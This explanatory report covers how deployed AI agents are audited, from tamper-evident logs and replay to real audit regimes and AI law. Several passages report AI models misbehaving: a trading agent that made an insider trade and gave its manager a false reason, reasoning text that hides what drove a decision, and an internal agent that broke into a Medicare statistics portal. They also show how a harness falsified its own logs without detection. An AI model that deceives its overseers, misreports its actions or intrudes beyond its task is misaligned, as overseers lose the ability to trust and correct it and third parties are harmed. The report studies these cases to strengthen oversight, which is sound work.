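| Approver | Senior buyer, 09:14, approved 200 bottles from this supplier | Approval system |
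| Executed action | Order for 200 bottles, $5,000, sent at 09:44 | Purchasing system |
| Outcome | 200 bottles delivered on 14 May; invoice matches | Warehouse and supplier |

The last column shows how far the auditor can trust each entry. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) grades every field of a similar record for a fictional share trade. The agent's stated reason is the only field that depends solely on the agent's own account. The paper also lists five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from an order to its purpose, model version and human intervention. No study in its review of research on trading agents recorded more than three of them.

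If the approver row is missing, the auditor can still establish that the agent proposed 240 bottles, that the check escalated the request and that an order for 200 went out. The smaller quantity suggests that somebody changed the order, but it could have been a senior buyer, a trainee or someone using the agent's login. She cannot tell whether a person with the right authority approved the order before it went out.

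Nian and colleagues express this as a general result. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and R the set of fields that the auditor can recover from all the relevant entries. Then

if some field in F is missing from R, the rule is undecidable

The approver is in F but not in R, and recording more stock counts would not change that. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, but it has a practical use. The distributor can write its rules first, list the fields each rule needs, and then design the log to record them.

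When a required approval can't be found, an auditor needs to know whether the log is complete to tell a violation from an undecidable case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a fictional firm which states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the firm has lost the log that would hold the approval, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. For another, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals has a complete log with no approval for that email, so sending it broke the firm's policy. Zhao and colleagues made up the case to teach their method, which they have not yet tested on real records.

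The claim "a senior buyer approves every escalated order" takes much less evidence to disprove than to confirm, because one unapproved order disproves it. To confirm it for May, the auditor has to match every escalated order to an approval and show that the list of escalated orders is complete. Each approval has to name the supplier and quantity, not just the task.

Recording input versions also helps an auditor find other decisions affected by the same error. If price list 31 gave the wrong pack size, she can search for every other order that used it. This is harder when an agent saves notes to its own memory. In Ren and colleagues' fictional example, a trading agent reads an altered headline on the first day, stores the belief that a share's outlook is positive, and buys on the third and fifth days. To find both purchases, an auditor needs a record of what the agent read from its memory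 as well as from the news feed.

### Hash chains, signatures and anchors

A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is record i, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting fingerprint. If someone changes the approved quantity in record 57 from 200 to 240, the record no longer matches h_57. If they also replace h_57, h_58 no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old h_57. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later fingerprint, which anyone with full control of the log can do in seconds.

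A *digital signature* makes this harder. The logging program signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and an auditor can verify the signature without knowing the key. An intruder who lacks the key can't produce a valid replacement chain, but the distributor's own administrator may hold the key.

*External anchoring* helps detect whether the administrator has rewritten the chain. Every hour, the program sends its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the orders, but a rewritten chain would no longer match it. Records made since the last anchor could still be changed without detection, which would affect up to 50 orders at the distributor's normal pace.

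| What went wrong | Chain alone | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder without the key rewrites the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| An administrator with the key rewrites the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected for anchored records |
| The program never logged an order | Missed | Missed | Missed |
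| The program logged something false | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These methods are fast enough for everyday use. Aegis, for example, signs and chains its records while adding only milliseconds to each action. But a company can't apply them retroactively, since signing an old log doesn't show that nobody edited it before it was signed.

Developers of such systems acknowledge the limits shown in the last two rows of the table. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log with external anchoring, lists completeness as a non-goal. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that anchoring a record doesn't automatically prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the contents are true.

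### Why the log needs a second writer

The software that runs an agent, called a *harness*, usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by the harness. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

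Logs can also lose information when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, it lost replies in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, though each log looked complete.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

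Comparing the log with a second one that the harness couldn't change worked much better. The second log held every message between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, the researchers detected 64 of 66 alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. All the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes. An operator who controlled both logs could still falsify them together, but the model's provider keeps its own copies, and all 708 from these runs matched the second log exactly.

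The distributor's purchasing system already keeps a second record of every order. Each night, a program can compare this record with the agent's log. If an order appears only in the purchasing system, the log is incomplete or someone else used the agent's token. If an order appears only in the log, it may have failed, or the agent may have invented it. Emails can be checked the same way against the mail server's records.

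Rhodes and Kang (2026) argue in *Proof of Execution* that a log's completeness depends on how a company sets up its systems, and that cryptography can't supply it. They propose giving the credentials for making changes to only one component, which must get a receipt from the log before it acts. The distributor's pre-execution check could serve as this component, since it already holds the purchasing token. If the log failed, ordering would stop too, so the distributor would need its fallback. An order placed with a stolen token would still bypass the agent's log, but the nightly comparison would reveal it.

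### What a model's explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the distributor should keep this text. If the agent wrote "40 cases left" when the shelf held 40 bottles, the auditor has a good lead. But the text may not describe what determined the order.

Researchers test this by adding a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason did so less than 20% of the time. But according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, though a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The agent's step-by-step calculation of a quantity may therefore be better evidence than a sentence justifying an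 order it would have placed anyway.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how the factors relate. An auditor can't verify that just by reading the explanation. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason. An auditor who relied on the agent's report would have accepted that reason. Auditors should therefore test explanations, usually by rerunning the decision with something changed.

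### Running the decision again

Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent proposed 240 bottles because its instructions still mentioned an old promotion. The original model is still available, so she runs it 20 times on the saved inputs, and it proposes more than 200 bottles in 14 runs. When she removes the mention of the promotion, it does so in two. This is strong evidence that the promotion affects what the model orders. It doesn't prove that the promotion caused this particular order, because the model sometimes proposes a large order without it.

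She needs many runs because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models' answers vary even when the randomness setting is zero, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial tasks in which leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable on identical inputs. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so repeatability does not show that a model makes good decisions.

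If the developer has withdrawn the model, the auditor can test only its successor. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. The result may help the distributor decide whether the problem persists, but it is weak evidence about what happened in May. A rerun is also weak evidence if the data has changed. If the agent looks up October's stock, finds 300 bottles and orders none, it has answered a different question from the one it faced in May, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out. The distributor therefore has to save the replies the agent received from its tools, along with the instructions and tool descriptions.

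An auditor can also replay a run from a recording, without calling the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) does this by supplying the stored replies of the model and tools. The auditor could use it to confirm that version 7 of the purchasing rules escalates an order for 240 bottles, or to check whether version 8 would have allowed it. The replay is exact, but it can't show why the model proposed 240.

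### How well existing software supports an audit

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects with a tool called Agent Audit. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept a model's input without checking it. The researchers argue that software with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

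That conclusion is plausible, but the scan is weak evidence for it. The tool looks for security flaws in code and doesn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a decision. Nian and colleagues, who helped develop the tool (*Agent Audit*, 2026), placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, argues that a flaw found in code may never occur in a real run.

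Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. A language model made this assessment from the source code. A second model agreed on 15 of the frameworks and gave the other partial credit. All 16 frameworks are open source, so large companies' private systems may do better.

### When the log is missing

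Even when the log is lost, a text may still contain evidence of which agent wrote each passage. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. The shifts are too small to noticeably affect the text's quality, but together they form a statistical pattern. An auditor with all the keys can work out which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

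In documents written by four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. The researchers then removed the agents' names from transcripts and used the method to find out which agent had caused a failure.

| Transcript | Responsible agent identified without the hidden pattern | With the hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

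The ranges cover three ways of searching a transcript. With the pattern, an auditor can recover a useful part of what was lost, but would still blame the wrong agent in about three-quarters of cases. The pattern works only if the company installed the keys beforehand, and heavy rewriting gradually erases it. The researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove or forge it.

At the distributor, this could help show which of several agents wrote a misleading report. It would be much less useful for a purchase order, which contains too few words to carry a clear pattern. It also couldn't identify the approver missing from the record, since a buyer's click leaves no trace in the agent's text.

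### Privacy, retention and records held by others

Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle than storage, because a log detailed enough for an audit may contain customers' addresses, staff names and passwords. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical run of eight events takes up about 1.1 kilobytes, and saved inputs can add 10 to 100 times as much. At 400 runs a day, the upper figure comes to only about 16 gigabytes a year.

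One way to protect people's privacy is to store less. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) keeps only fingerprints of the prompts and replies by default. If somebody else has kept the text, an auditor can check that it matches the fingerprint, but otherwise she has nothing to read. A plain fingerprint also does little to protect short data such as a phone number, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

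*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts sensitive contents and permanently clears them when the retention period ends. The log keeps the decision and a fingerprint of the contents, so an auditor can still verify the hash chain and prove that a check escalated an order. However, the auditor can't prove what a deleted customer message said or evaluate any rule that depends on it.

The distributor should therefore set a separate retention period for each field. It could keep quantities, rule results and approvals for as long as a supplier can dispute an invoice, or longer if the law requires it, and delete customers' messages after 90 days. If an investigation begins, someone has to suspend the deletion. The distributor should also limit access to the log, because a buyer who can read every entry may see more personal data than the agent could.

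Even a perfect internal log lacks facts that other companies hold, such as what the supplier loaded onto the truck and which version of the model the provider ran. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the complete record. The distributor can make this easier by sending its request number with every order and asking suppliers to return it on invoices. Its contracts also need to give it the right to obtain the relevant records and require the other companies to keep them for as long as it keeps its own. If the provider deletes its copies after 30 days, an auditor who starts in October can't use them to check what happened in May.

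## Who audits deployed systems, and what have audits found?

Even a complete log is useful only if somebody reads it. At the distributor, the reader could be its own finance staff, an outside firm it hires or a government inspector.

| Type of audit | Access | Independence from the company | Power to require changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Almost everything, at any time | Low, because the reviewers work there | Whatever management grants |
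| Independent audit | What the contract or the law provides | Higher, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor | Usually none, apart from refusing to sign or publishing criticism |
| Regulatory inspection | Whatever the law lets inspectors demand | High | Orders, fines and sometimes bans |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the European Union's AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to provide access to its AI systems. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. These powers mainly cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other deployers.

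### Robodebt: following an unlawful rule

An auditor can confirm that every decision followed a rule without checking whether the rule was right or lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the rule itself also needs checking. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The software used no machine learning. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight, but benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

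Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income for every fortnight on benefits and generate a debt, even though she had correctly reported earning nothing. An auditor who checked such decisions by repeating the software's calculation would get the same A$1,000 and find no errors, no matter how many decisions they checked.

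Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the planned averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. That investigation led to clearer letters and more help for people disputing a debt, but it didn't settle whether the debts were legal. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later agreed to refund about A$750 million to roughly 380,000 people.

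An auditor therefore has to ask which law or contract authorizes a rule, and what happens to people who don't fit the rule's assumptions. Checking a few cases against independent evidence, such as payslips, would have revealed more about Robodebt than recalculating a million debts. The distributor could make the same kind of mistake if its software deducted 5% from every late supplier's invoice. The software might calculate every deduction correctly even though the deductions breached the suppliers' contracts.

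### How many decisions should an auditor check?

Software can check every order against a numerical rule such as a spending limit. An auditor needs a sample when a person has to look at each case, for instance to compare an order with the supplier's paperwork. If one decision in 1,000 breaks a rule, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no violations is

(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 0.74

The auditor would therefore miss the problem about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 cases, for the same reason that 3,000 clean orders were needed to put a limit on the error rate. At 20 minutes per case, that would take 1,000 hours instead of 100.

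Auditors can find more violations with the same effort by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. In 250 days the distributor's agent places 100,000 orders. Suppose 100 of them break a rule, and 80 of those are among 5,000 higher-risk orders, such as those from new suppliers or just below the spending ceiling.

| | All orders | Violations | Random sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
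| Higher-risk orders | 5,000 | 80 | About 15 | 250 |
| Other orders | 95,000 | 20 | About 285 | 50 |
| Chance of missing every violation | | | 74% | About 2% |

The weighted sample will contain about four violations in 300 orders, but that 1.3% rate overstates the rate across all orders because the auditor deliberately sampled where violations were more common. Each higher-risk order in her sample represents 20 orders, and each of the others represents 1,900. If all four violations are in the higher-risk group, she estimates 4 × 20 = 80 violations, or 0.08% of all orders, close to the true 0.1%. But a single violation among the other 50 sampled orders would add 1,900 to the estimate, so a risk-weighted sample is much less reliable for estimating the number of violations than for finding them.

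Weighted sampling also depends on the auditor's idea of risk. If all 100 violations were among the supposedly safe orders, the weighted sample would miss all of them about 95% of the time, which is worse than a random sample. As with the buyer's reviews, some of the cases should therefore be chosen at random.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City provides the most detailed evidence on compulsory audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Under a US federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a harmful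 disparity, but the city's law does not set a minimum ratio.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites an earlier study by Wright and colleagues that found published audit reports from only 5% of 391 employers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the other 95% may not have broken it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report ignored the law or had nothing to report.

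For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

The published ratios may hide larger disparities, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

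s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

If the tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of those in the most selected group, the first group's reported impact ratio would be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the group of another 50 applicants were unknown, the first group's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and its impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to the same one. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled those whose group was known, the figure fell to 28%.

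Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law also permits artificial test data when real data is scarce, and 16% of the reports used such data. One of these audits gave invented applicants random scores, so its results can't show how a tool treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

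In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, covering its work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

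The agency also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, 75% of the test calls never reached the agency, so a low number of complaints was very weak evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

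### Audits of governments' own algorithms

Public bodies also use software to make decisions about people. Auditing an entire process can find problems that an overall average hides. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing organisation Eticas, examined how Barcelona's public employment agency shortlisted job seekers between September 2017 and September 2022. The data contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. Staff chose search terms, the commercial platform TalentClue returned matching profiles, and staff picked a shortlist for the employer.

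Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these totals would have found nothing wrong, but the breakdown by type of job gave a different result.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
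| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |

The audit could not show what caused these gaps. The data contained no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The agency did not record the search terms or why staff rejected candidates, and neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching logic. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing from the data. The system may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data.

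An audit's result can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the rates for both groups roughly halved. Galdón-Clavell argues that deployers should monitor such figures continuously as well as commissioning periodic audits. The five-year trend supports her point, though organisations like hers could benefit from selling that service.

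Auditors can examine only the systems they know about. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies could be using more tools or reporting more of them, and the count doesn't show how many they left out. The distributor could compile a more reliable list by asking each department and also checking which programs hold credentials for its purchasing system.

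### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include many systems used in hiring. A model that screened the distributor's job applicants would be high-risk, but the ordering agent probably would not.

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
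| Human oversight | The deployer assigns competent people to oversee the system |
| Monitoring | The deployer watches the system in use and reports risks to the provider and the authorities |
| Serious incidents | The provider reports them to the authorities, usually within 2 to 15 days depending on severity |

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, because it would let the distributor delete the record of its May olive oil order in November.

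These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

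The date for reporting serious incidents is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the July postponement did not change that article. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report before then. Once the duty takes effect, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer has to report an incident itself if it can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

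US financial regulators approach the subject through existing duties of supervision and record-keeping. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the independence, expertise and influence to get a model changed. That remains a useful test for any internal review. But they wrote the guidance for quantitative models, such as those that estimate credit losses, so it does not directly address an agent that can move money. A bank should confirm what its supervisor currently expects before relying on the guidance.

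FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, first addressed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, the report sets out considerations for supervision, record-keeping, testing and continuous monitoring when agents carry out multi-step tasks. They connect these to FINRA's existing rules on supervision and business records. A broker whose agent places trades would therefore need to show both that each trade was acceptable and how it supervised the agent's actions.

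### The Medicare portal breach

Reporting deadlines matter because the organisation that an agent harms may not notice. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released after a senator's request. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

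| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
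| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The public learns of it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs. Finding it took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies found out nine days after the email.

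OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. If the agent had taken patients' records, those patients would have had no warning for three months.

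A deadline like the EU's would have solved only part of this problem. Fifteen days from 12 August would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The EU duty also covers only high-risk systems on the European market, so it would not apply to an internal research agent, and it requires a report to the authorities rather than to the affected organisation.

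The distributor can't rely on a senator to obtain documents for it, so its contracts could require suppliers and AI providers to report any incident involving its systems within, say, three days of discovery, to an address that someone monitors around the clock. It should also check its own logs for intrusions, because suppliers and providers may not notice every breach.

### Cost, confidentiality and who pays

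Companies' simplest objection to audits is their cost, which weighs most heavily on small firms. The EU cited a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for postponing its rules. A thousand hours of sampling would be hard to justify for a tool that orders cleaning supplies. But the cost depends on how the audit is designed. Software can check every order against numerical rules, leaving auditors time for cases that need judgement. A lawyer may need only a few days to answer a legal question, and a firm answer before Robodebt's launch could have saved A$750 million in refunds.

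Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. A vendor may fear that an auditor will reveal its methods to competitors, and a detailed report on a company's security could help an attacker. These are good reasons to limit what an auditor publishes, but weaker reasons to limit what she sees, since a contract can bind her to secrecy. In Barcelona, the auditors couldn't separate the software's effect from the staff's, partly because they lacked access to TalentClue's matching logic. A deployer has the most influence over an auditor's access before it signs the contract with the vendor.

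The dispute over payment is about whether an auditor will criticise a client who can hire someone else next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor in New York who judged whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. Leniency could explain this, but employers with bad results may also have published nothing because they stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

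Defenders of the arrangement can point out that companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and that an auditor who approves everything may lose credibility. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry. But other funding can also restrict an audit. The Barcelona audit's funding limited it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy or reliability.

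Independence from the company also doesn't ensure that an auditor will find problems. New York's enforcement agency wasn't paid by the employers it oversaw, yet it found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The distributor could test an auditor's skill the same way as a buyer's, by planting a few known violations in a copy of its records.
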